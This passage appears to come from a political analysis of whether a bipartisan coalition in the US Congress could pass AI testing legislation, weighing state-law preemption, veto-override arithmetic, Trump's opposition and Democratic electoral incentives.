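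The alliance against preemption is also likely to break up if the alliance for testing persuades Congress to seriously consider a federal testing standard. Its members agree that Congress shouldn't override state laws without offering something in return. Some Democrats would accept preemption in exchange for a strong federal standard, but a Republican who cares mainly about states' rights might reject the same deal.

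### Can an alliance survive the president?

Solender points out that Congress tends to cooperate after a crisis. After the pandemic and the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, members of both parties voted for large laws on infrastructure and semiconductors and for the first major gun safety law in decades. In the Senate, 19 Republicans voted for the infrastructure law, 17 for the semiconductor law and 15 for the gun law. If 56 Democrats voted together for an AI law, similar Republican support would give it 71 to 75 votes, more than the 67 the Senate needs to override a veto.

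There are other reasons to expect an alliance to last. The parties have not settled into opposing positions on AI, so a Republican can support testing without seeming to change sides. The leading companies have already accepted outside assessments under Trump's October agreement, which weakens the claim that testing would ruin them. Each new incident would probably bring a few more members into the alliance, as the Hugging Face attack seems to have done.

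However, President Joe Biden supported all three of those laws, which seriously weakens them as precedents. Trump urged Republicans to vote against the infrastructure bill, but he was out of office and couldn't veto it. An AI bill in 2027 would go to Trump, who has called the problem a hoax, and overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and two thirds of the House.

Republicans have rarely been willing to override Trump's vetoes, and they evidently find it much harder to support a bill after he has rejected it. In his first term, Congress overrode one of his ten vetoes. In January 2026, the House failed to override his vetoes of two minor bills, about a water pipeline in Colorado and land for a Native American tribe in Florida, although both had passed without recorded opposition.

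Democrats could break the alliance too. In *Insecure Majorities* (2016), the political scientist Frances Lee argued that parties cooperate less when either could win control of Congress at the next election, because a joint success gives voters less reason to change who is in charge. Some Democrats already treat AI as a partisan issue. Slotkin told Time magazine, "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing." Hickenlooper wants a Senate committee on AI partly because it would help make Democrats "the party Americans trust". With a presidential election in 2028 and an unpopular Republican record on AI, some Democrats may prefer a bill that Trump vetoes, which they could campaign on, to a weak one that he signs.

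A narrow testing law still seems possible before then, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill in his first term, but Congress overrode his veto because so many Republicans considered the bill essential. A testing law he would sign has a better chance. The October agreement already has his name on it, and Congress could make its outside assessments compulsory and present that as completing his work. Many Democrats would find such a law too weak. Hawley might not, since he describes his own bill as strengthening what the administration already does.
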